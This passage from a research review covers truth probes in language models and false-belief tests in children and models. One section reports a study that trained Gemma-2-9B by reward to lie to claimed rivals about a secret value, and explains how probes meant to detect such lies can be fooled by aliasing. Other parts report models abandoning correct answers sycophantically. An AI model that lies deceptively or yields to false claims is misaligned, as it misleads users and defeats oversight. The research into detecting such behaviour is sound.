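| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Both columns rise together, probably because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that rescaling produces the separation in Pythia, so the cancellation mechanism may be specific to small networks. But in Pythia, as in small networks, truth becomes more readable with more training text at a fixed number of parameters.

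### Alice, Bob and a model trained to be wrong

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. Bob's mistakes follow rules. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's most populous city, much like mistaking Sydney for the capital of Australia. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 models.

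Before running the experiments, they set out three hypotheses about what such a model represents:

- **Context-dependent knowledge:** the model represents what Alice knows only when Alice is present, so the truth can't be read in Bob's prompts.
- **Context-independent knowledge:** the model represents both Alice's and Bob's answers whoever is present.
- **The chameleon:** the model always represents the truth, or some typical point of view, and adjusts its output to suit the context.

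To choose between them, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They compared the results with a ceiling, which is how well a probe reads the truth in Alice's prompts, and a floor, which is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers happens to match the truth in his prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and 75% when the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The probes could not have done this if the model's knowledge of the truth were present only in Alice's prompts.

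Probes trained on Bob's answers also worked on Alice's prompts, which favours context-independent knowledge over the chameleon. This evidence is weaker, though, because some of Bob's rules depend on features a model might represent anyway. In one task, his answer depends on whether a sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

Probes found little signal in early layers and read the truth most reliably from middle layers. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed Bob's output instead. But a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts still read the truth from the final layer, with an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. The late-layer failures therefore came from applying probes trained on Alice's prompts to Bob's.

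### What an earlier sentence does to the reading

Unlike a prompt that only names Bob, a prompt from a user who insists on Sydney contains the false claim itself. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how earlier statements change a truth probe's output, using two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo-7B. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without any context gave answers to school science questions an average probability of 0.50. The average was 0.78 when statements supporting the answer came first, and 0.24 when statements contradicting it came first.

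A sensible reader would also update on relevant evidence, but the same probe responded to irrelevant text too. An unrelated statement typically shifted it 90% as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters shifted it slightly more than a relevant statement did. Training the probe on examples that included relevant statements lowered both figures to between 50% and 60%. The 13B model was not consistently better. If a probe's output drops after "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the probe may therefore be responding only to the presence of an extra sentence, so an experimenter needs to insert a neutral sentence for comparison.

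Schouten and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B. In the later layers of the tuned model, the reading depended more on whether the prompt had called an earlier statement correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when its own assessment disagrees. One pair of models is weak evidence for that explanation, although the explanation would fit Yao and colleagues' results, where most of the tuned models gave way easily in conversation.

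### When a probe reads the expected answer

A more basic problem is that a probe can learn the wrong property without anyone noticing. In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements either honestly or deceptively. Probes in the middle layers could predict the verdict that the instruction called for in both cases. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers swap the answer. That may be right, but under the deceptive instruction the required verdict is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign reversed. This result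 therefore can't show which of the two the model represents.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the model's answer can differ from the true one. The system prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. The model should report the value truthfully to a speaker who claims to be an ally, and report the opposite to one who claims to be a rival. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two possible answers, so a probe can't succeed by reading which letter the model is about to produce. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing this game until it lied to rivals every time.

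A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUC of 0.006 at the final layer on conversations with rivals. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the probe was ranking the cases almost perfectly in reverse. With allies, the true value and the required answer always agree, so you can't tell from the training data which one the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals they always disagree, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the truth must score 0.994 for the required answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

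The control trains the probe on both kinds of conversation, so that the two labels differ in some examples. That probe scored 1.000 on the same activations where the other scored 0.006. It had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a real model may not have. The comparison shows that the true value was still recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the extra examples.

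A second control is to use the same probe for every wording of the system prompt. When Jayabahu retrained the ally probe for each of 14 wordings on Llama-3.1-8B, its score on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had inverted the model's representation of the truth. A single probe trained on one reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Testing only on ally conversations, like those used in training, would not have revealed this difference.

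A weakness of the game is that the prompt states the secret value, so a probe might only find a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, so the most important case, in which a model reliably lies about a value it had to infer, remains untested.

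Aliasing also occurs without any lying. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. An affirmative sentence is true when it names two things that belong together, such as the Sun and "star", whereas a negated sentence that names them is false. A direction computed from both kinds of sentence scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer probes mostly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and that a general truth direction takes over by the middle layers.

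When a user is right and the model agrees, the truth, the user's belief and the expected reply coincide, so a probe trained on such conversations could be detecting any of them. (Probes can also detect another person's belief, as a later section discusses.) *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of four kinds of truth worked on the other three but failed on sycophantic lies, where a model abandoned its answer for that of a supposed expert. By Jayabahu's argument, this failure alone doesn't show that the model no longer represented the truth. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed nearly as well as the best specialised probes, which suggests that the model still held some information about the truth that a probe could detect.

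### How large a model has to be

Truth is partly readable in models far smaller than Llama-2-13B. Vicidomini tested 14 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 250 pairs of true and false statements, and recorded how often each model could complete similar facts unaided. Seven of the models show the pattern.

| Model | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.76 |
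| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.64 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 38% | 0.76 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, the truth is more readable in larger models. Across families, parameter count is a poor guide, since Phi-2 does no better than a Qwen model less than a fifth of its size. Knowledge explains part of the pattern. On 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce, the probe's AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.85 on the harder set. A small model that does encode truth may therefore appear not to, because it doesn't know the facts being tested.

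These results are compatible with Marks and Tegmark's because the tests differ. Vicidomini trained and tested each probe on the same kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a direction learned from one topic works on another, and found that this generalization improved between 7 and 70 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found that the direction for affirmative sentences and the general truth direction are more consistent in more capable models. In Mallen and colleagues' models, probes also recovered a larger share of the truth in Bob's prompts when the base model was more capable.

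Nobody has found a model size at which truth suddenly becomes readable. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the internal signal strengthens steadily with size, from 8.1 times the noise in a Llama model of 1 billion parameters to 11.2 times in one of 8 billion, and from 8.4 to 14.9 times between Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion. The closest result to a threshold is for a different ability, tracking which items a prompt has paired together. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes for these pairings stayed near chance in Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters and worked from 1 billion upward. A model that can't track such pairings would presumably also struggle to track who said what, but the experiment didn't involve truth or speakers.

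An apparent threshold can also come from the probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a law in which how close a probe gets to its best possible performance depends on the number of labelled examples multiplied by the square root of the model's parameter count. Under that law, a probe on a model with a quarter of the parameters needs twice as many labels to get equally close. A researcher who uses the same 200 examples for every model will underestimate how readable the small ones are.

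### Readable does not mean used

A probe is a calculation by the researcher which shows that some weighted sum of a model's activations tracks the truth, but the model's later layers may never compute that sum or act on it. Marks and Tegmark's results already suggested this, since their logistic probes classified statements well but had much less effect on the 13B model's verdicts.

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) shows that a model's internal truth signal and its written explanation can diverge under pressure from users. It measured the internal signal with a probe trained on neutral prompts, and sycophantic replies clustered where that score stayed high while the score of the written explanation dropped. Jain and colleagues' probes for modes of sycophancy were also only weakly tied to behaviour, since deleting the signals they detected barely changed what the model did.

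Jayabahu tested directly whether Gemma-2-9B uses the information each probe detects, by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations while it talked to rivals. In the model trained by reward to lie, adding the direction that predicted the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that lied only because it was instructed to, adding the same kind of direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the secret value was 1. The ally probe's direction moved that share between 16% and 93%, although it predicted the truth much less accurately. Even this larger effect may be a general push toward answering "1", because Jayabahu added the same amount in every conversation, whatever the true value was.

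## When children and models can say what someone else wrongly believes

A model that still favours Canberra as Australia's capital after a user insists on Sydney also has to recognise what the user believes. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since the early 1980s, and researchers now give language models versions of the same test.

### Where will Maxi look?

A child hears a story in which Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard. The child then has to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know that the chocolate has moved.

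This is the false-belief task. Wimmer and Perner published the first results in 1983, as Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

Some later experiments found that three-year-olds could pass, so Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at about three years and eight months, and by five most of them were right. The age at which they improved varied between countries. Some versions of the task were easier, such as those that present the move as a trick on the character, but they were easier at every age, and children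 still improved as they got older. The meta-analysis concludes that children's understanding of belief itself changes in these years, and that confusing test questions can't explain the younger children's failures.

A child who guessed between the two cupboards would be right half the time. The youngest children do much worse because, when asked about Maxi's belief, they name the cupboard where they know the chocolate is.

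Children make the same mistake about themselves. Gopnik and Astington (1988) showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then asked what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Three-year-olds often answered "pencils". Wellman and colleagues found that children do about equally well on questions about their own past beliefs and about other people's. Being unable to observe other people's minds therefore can't fully explain the difficulty, since these children had held the false belief themselves a minute earlier.

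Researchers still argue about what the task measures. To pass it, a child must hold back what they know as well as work out what Maxi believes. Some psychologists think that even children under two understand false beliefs, and fail only because the usual task demands too much language. Others think that only tests in language can settle the matter. (A later section discusses whether passing the task also helps children decide whom to trust.)

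### The dispute over large models

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that large language models might have learned to identify other people's false beliefs as a by-product of learning to predict text. The published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used 40 false-belief tasks. Each task included a false-belief story, three control stories in which the character knew the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. The oldest models passed none of the tasks, while GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

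Tomer Ullman (2023) replied by making small changes to the stories. In one, a bag is mislabelled but transparent, so the character can see what it contains. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a 2023 paper by Sclar and colleagues improved models' scores by keeping an explicit record of what each character believed, and argued that scale alone would not solve the problem. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues used a search program to generate harder stories, and on some sets GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%.

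In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues found that people and models both made almost no errors on the standard false-belief story, so it no longer separated them. They pointed out that the models might have succeeded through simpler processes than tracking beliefs, since models such as ChatGPT had made mistakes when asked about the character who moved the object instead of the one who was away.

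A right answer to the standard story is weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs. Stories in which somebody leaves the room and an object moves nearly always end with that person looking in the old place, so a model that has read many of them can finish a new one without working out what anyone believes. A wrong answer to an altered story doesn't show that a model never tracks beliefs, because it may track them unreliably, or track them but still give the familiar ending. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a set of stories in which the familiar ending is right half the time.

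### Stories that defeat a fixed habit

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on stories of this kind. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. In half the versions David is out when she moves it, and in the other half he watches her and then goes out. The last sentence stops just before the location, and it mentions David's thoughts in some versions but not in others.

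| | "David thinks the wine is in the …" | "David goes to get the wine from the …" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | garage | garage |
| David saw the move | fridge | fridge |

The researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the two locations and count the more likely one as its answer. They use 192 passages, made up of 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions also vary the order in which the locations appear.

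Each passage in which David missed the move is paired with one in which he saw it, and the right answer is the opposite. A model that always answers "garage" therefore scores 50% on this test, as does one that answers "garage" after "thinks" and "fridge" after "goes to get". A model can score higher only by responding to some difference between the paired passages, though it might rely on a shallow cue such as the word "watches".

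The 41 models were right 56.4% of the time on average. Trott and colleagues found that whether the character had seen the move had a statistically reliable effect on the answers of 14 models. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7% of the time.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but there were many exceptions. OLMo 2 13B scored higher than OLMo 2 32B, and a supplementary set of seven larger models, most with at least 70 billion parameters, ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. Instruction-tuned models averaged 59.4% when they finished a sentence and 62% when they answered a question, so the sentence-completion format lowered their scores only slightly.

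### How the ability develops during training

Finished models can't show when the ability appeared or what came before it. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same 192 passages to copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at intervals during training. "Mentalizing" is psychologists' word for reasoning about what others believe.

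| Model | Training text (tokens) | Accuracy during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, up to 12 billion parameters | 299 billion | stays at chance at every size |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | little or no improvement |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | rises late |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | rises late and ends highest |

Neither a large model nor a large amount of training text was enough alone. Pythia-12B has nearly as many parameters as the best OLMo model but was trained on about a seventeenth as much text, while OLMo 2 1B was trained on plenty of text but gained little from it. The two families also differ in training data and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of text. The two larger OLMo models provide better evidence, because each improved as it was trained on more text.

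Trott and colleagues had found that only parameter count predicted accuracy, but they had looked for a separate effect of training text across finished models. Rivière and colleagues tested whether parameter count and training text work in combination, and found that they do.

Models also learn to say what someone else wrongly believes long after they have learned many facts. Pythia-6.9B knew most of Ravfogel and colleagues' simple facts by the end of training but stayed at chance on the false-belief passages. OLMo 2 7B and 13B got above chance only after training on vastly more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. Most children can do this by age five.

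Rivière and colleagues think the best evidence of mentalizing comes from passages in which David doesn't see the wine being moved and the last sentence doesn't mention his thoughts. On these passages, OLMo 2 13B was slightly above chance at the last checkpoint of pretraining's main stage. Its average over all of pretraining was 29.5%, which makes the model look like a three-year-old who names the wine's real location, but that average includes all the early checkpoints.

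Accuracy on those passages jumped suddenly. At about the same time, it dropped below chance on passages where David saw the wine being moved and the last sentence says what he "thinks". A general shift toward answering "garage", the wine's first location, would produce both changes, because that answer is right in the first case and wrong in the second. But that shift alone wouldn't raise overall accuracy, which did rise, so the model probably became both more likely to answer "garage" and more sensitive to what David had seen.

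Post-training markedly raised OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on the passages that Rivière and colleagues consider most informative, where the model had the most room to improve. Accuracy on sentences containing "thinks" hardly changed, so the model kept making the same mistake about characters who had seen everything.

### Facts about the story come first

A reader can't tell what David believes without knowing where the wine started, where it ended up and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues added questions about these facts, such as where the object was at the end of the story and who put it in its first location.

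OLMo 2 13B learned to report both locations before it did well on false-belief questions, and it was more accurate on the locations. It also learned to identify who had moved the object. One would expect this order if tracking a situation helps a model track beliefs about it.

Other answers were less consistent. When asked who had put the wine in the garage, the model leaned toward Marta throughout training, although it was David. Rewording the questions so that they differed only in the location didn't remove the error. The model could therefore often say where David thought the wine was, but not that he had put it there.

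OLMo 2 13B also made mistakes about Marta's beliefs. She moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the" the model favoured the garage, the old location. Of the other models, only the tiny Pythia-14M did the same. OLMo 2 13B also favoured the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, even though the question was about Marta. Some of its success with David may therefore come from a general association between this kind of story and the old location, which happens to be the right answer for him.

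### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same tendency in 17 open-weight models from six families. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the character held a false belief, but worse when the belief was true. The word "thinks" accounts for much of this. It improved models' performance on false-belief passages and reduced it on true-belief ones, while sentences without the word had the opposite effect. Children find false beliefs harder than true ones, so a test that used only false-belief stories would make the larger models' performance seem closer to that of adults than it is.

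The way people use "thinks" may explain this. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the shop would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the shop". Saying "Alex thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes otherwise. A model trained on a lot of such text could learn to expect a mistake after "thinks", even when the story makes clear that Alex saw everything.

People have the same bias. When Trott and colleagues reanalysed their human data, "thinks" had a stronger effect on people than on about half of the models and a weaker effect than on the other half. But whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models. Word statistics could be enough to teach a model the hint that "thinks" carries, but using the rest of the story as people do seems to require something these models mostly lacked.

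Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the bias somewhat and that further training for reasoning strengthened it. They could also change the models' answers by adjusting an internal direction associated with "think". This links the behaviour to the word more directly than comparing scores can.

### Longer conversations and stronger models

These experiments leave out the strongest models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results for several 2026 models on FANToM, a 2023 benchmark in which people miss parts of a conversation as they join and leave it. A model reads the whole conversation and answers several kinds of question about who knows what. Under the strictest score, it gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every question correctly.

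The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. In the new run GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also passed 60. People scored 87.5 in the original study. The comparison with 2023 is approximate because the new run used a fifth of the scenarios and had a language model mark the answers, but the marking is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

Some of the remaining errors resemble a young child's. In one conversation, Nathaniel arrives after Josue has described volunteering in a village in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite error. When asked to list who knew something, it left out people who had not explicitly said they knew it. Models did better at choosing between two possible beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something, whereas people did about equally well at both.

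The benchmark also contains mistakes. In one scenario, when Nina returns to the conversation, Collin greets her as Elena, who had heard about his family's New Year tradition. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, which is at least as sensible if Collin has mistaken her for Elena. GPT-5.5's score of 67.4 therefore understates how often it followed the conversation, by an unknown amount.

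### When the false belief is the user's

In all of these tests, the false belief belongs to a third party. In the Sydney exchange, the person with the false belief is talking to the model. Suzgun and colleagues' KaBLE benchmark includes this case, and is the source of the gap mentioned earlier between the speaker's beliefs and someone else's.

KaBLE starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half of them true and half altered to make them false. Each sentence appears in 13 tasks, which makes 13,000 questions. In the task that matters most here, the user states a belief and then asks about it:

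> I believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Do I believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney?

The options are "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", whether or not the sentence is true, because the question is about the user, who has just answered it. (The Sydney sentence is an illustration in KaBLE's format.)

The 2025 version of the study covers 24 models. In *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, Dolan (2025) reports that GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the user's true beliefs and 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, confirmed over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, confirmed 94.2% of false beliefs, so a stronger reasoner isn't necessarily better at acknowledging a user's false beliefs.

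Newer models have improved much more at reporting other people's beliefs than the user's. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) compares models released before GPT-4o with GPT-4o and its successors.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recognising false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when a third person's belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |
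| Drop when the user's belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |

The newer models identified a third person's false beliefs 95% of the time and the user's 62.6% of the time. The second and third rows should look alike if models simply couldn't represent false beliefs.

### The mistake is correcting too soon

The typical wrong answer in KaBLE corrects the user's belief instead of saying whether the user holds it. For example, when asked whether the user believes that Australia's capital is Sydney, the model replies, accurately, that the capital is Canberra.

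The models failed to acknowledge the false belief, often because they were correcting it. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* mistakenly reported that all the models "failed to correct the false belief", and warned about mental health care, where challenging a patient's false beliefs can be important. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School accurately describes the error as "a premature fact check". He would like a model to first register what the speaker believes, then check it.

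A tutor needs to know the truth and also be able to say what a student believes. A student who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may misunderstand why Canberra exists, and a tutor who can't say what the student believes will have trouble finding that out. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, gives a similar example. A user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks ChatGPT what fraction the user believes people use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%".

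### What changes when the user says "I doubt it"

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested whether fact-checking causes the error. They asked ten open-weight models, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family, KaBLE's first-person question and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions.

With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

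The reversal makes sense if models are answering whether the user should doubt the claim rather than whether the user does. Suppose a user seriously doubts that Canberra is the capital of Australia and asks "Do I seriously doubt it?" A model that checks the fact finds that the doubt is mistaken and may answer "no". If the user doubts that Sydney is the capital, the doubt is justified, and the same check leads to "yes".

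The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When another model classified a sample of it by strategy, 42.9% of cases included fact-checking. When the claim was false, answers that followed a fact-check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This correlation doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, since some prompts might encourage both, so Nguyen and Salim also added instructions that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table gives accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

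| User's expression | No added instruction | Fact-check required | Fact-check allowed | Fact-check forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

One sentence of instruction can't teach a model to represent beliefs, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning the model says whether the claim is true when the user asked what someone believes.

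Their account doesn't explain everything. If checking a doubted false claim leads to "yes", requiring the check should have raised accuracy in the last row, but accuracy fell. Perhaps some models went straight from "this claim is false" to "no" without working out what that meant for a doubt. The right answer is also always "yes", so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would appear to fix the problem. Even with fact-checking forbidden, the models got about a fifth of the false beliefs in the first row wrong.

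Nguyen and Salim guarded against that last kind of agreeableness in a separate experiment. They reduced the model's attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, to the user's claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy in confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Accuracy fell only from 83% to 80% when the model was asked whether the same claims were true and should have said "no", so it had not simply become more inclined to say "yes". But the other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects, so this is evidence about one model.

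### Is the question too strange to be a fair test?

People who have just said what they believe don't usually ask whether they believe it. A listener who assumes the question has a point will most likely conclude that the speaker wants to know whether the belief is right. If so, "No, it's Canberra" is a helpful answer, and KaBLE marks a model down for correctly inferring what the speaker meant.

Models take some account of whether a speaker is asserting a sentence or only reading it aloud. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because saying that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it, a problem known as Moore's paradox. The models mostly recognised that such sentences are odd, and accepted them much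 more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the worksheet setting raised acceptance by 40 percentage points, compared with 15 for an ordinary sentence.

So it's plausible that a model would treat an odd question as a request for something else. Zheng and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the models have much insight into the speaker. They asked the models what they, the models, would say in various states of mind, and separately what state of mind a speaker must be in to say each sentence. The answers didn't match. Some models named the paradox in their reasoning and applied a rule about it.

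The oddness of the question can't explain the whole pattern, however. "I am 80% confident that the capital is Sydney. Am I 80% confident of that?" is just as strange as the same question with 100%. In the five largest models Nguyen and Salim tested, accuracy stayed at 73% or higher for every level of confidence up to 80%. At 100%, it fell by 18 to 48 points when the claim was false and barely changed when the claim was true. The models seem inclined to correct a speaker who expresses certainty, but not one who hedges.

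Questions about James's beliefs are equally redundant, and newer models answer them well. That comparison is less decisive, because "Does James believe it?" is an ordinary reading-comprehension question, while people rarely need to ask others about their own beliefs. The wording of the first-person question can also make the problem worse. Dolan reports that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when "Do I believe" became "Do I really believe". A person might hear "really" as an invitation to reconsider, so some of that drop is due to the question's wording.

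Zou's example is harder to dismiss in this way, because the question of what fraction "I believe" people use has a clear answer that isn't yes or no. But it is a single example from an interview. A better test would give the model a reason to use the belief, for instance by asking where a user who thinks Sydney is the capital would fly to visit Parliament. Correcting the user would still be useful, but it wouldn't answer the question.

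### Fact over belief, belief over fact

The typical error on KaBLE is the opposite of factual sycophancy. The model denies or ignores a belief the user has just stated because the belief is false, whereas a sycophantic model agrees that the false belief is true. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100% on KaBLE's first-person questions, but it would also agree with users who mistakenly think Sydney is the capital of Australia.

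The same model can make both errors. In Nguyen and Salim's attention experiment, Llama-3.1-8B failed to confirm 41% of users' false beliefs before any intervention, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it gave up most of its correct answers under pressure. The questions were different, but a general tendency to favor either the facts or the user would hardly explain both results. How the model interprets the question seems to matter more.

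Tracking a character's false belief also doesn't protect a model from adopting a user's false belief. OLMo 2 7B was one of only two models in Rivière and colleagues' study that improved on the false-belief passages during pretraining. But in Yao and colleagues' conversations, tuned OLMo 2 models of about the same size changed even their most confident answers.

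## How models compute that a belief and the world differ

Researchers can't tell from scores on false-belief stories how a model reached its answers, so they have also examined models' activations. They first checked whether a character's belief could be read from the activations, then looked for the steps that lead to the answer.

### Reading Noor's belief and the facts separately

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or misses it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave stories like this to Mistral-7B-Instruct, each followed by a statement about the pitcher. They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether Noor would think so.

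| | "It contains almond milk" | "It contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap | true, and Noor thinks so | false, and Noor thinks so |
| Noor missed the swap | true, but Noor thinks it's false | false, but Noor thinks it's true |

Noor's opinion matches the facts in half of these cases, so a probe that detected only the facts would predict Noor's opinion no better than chance. The design therefore avoids the aliasing that Jayabahu found in truth probes.

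Zhu and colleagues probed each attention head separately. Each layer has many of these small components, which bring information from earlier words to the position the model is processing. Probes recovered the facts from heads throughout most of the model. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads were at chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

The researchers then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that represented "Noor believes this and it is false". When the character had missed the change, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 33% to 66% and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat's from 47% to 74%. Shifting Mistral's activations in a random direction left its accuracy at 33%. When the character had seen the change, the intervention lowered both models' accuracy by about ten points.

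A general shift toward attributing outdated beliefs would produce gains and losses like these, so it helps to look at the share of stories that a model got right in both versions. That share rose from 31% to 58% for Mistral, but only from 37% to 38% for DeepSeek. The push made Mistral better at telling the two situations apart, whereas in DeepSeek it mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

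Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. Probes read the facts of the story with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. They read the character's belief less accurately, at about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this gap to Llama's training on nearly seven times as much text. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by as much as 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but very little in Llama-2-70B.

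The belief readings were also fragile. Ten random tokens before the statement lowered their accuracy, as did an irrelevant statement from another story, but readings of the facts barely changed. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help, although it should have removed an ambiguity.

These early results come from models that are now old. They show that a model can represent a character's belief separately from the facts, and that changing the model's activations can change its answers, but they don't explain how the model computes an answer from the story.

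### How a model looks back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced those steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It gets to "coffee" in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. These marks are called ordering IDs.
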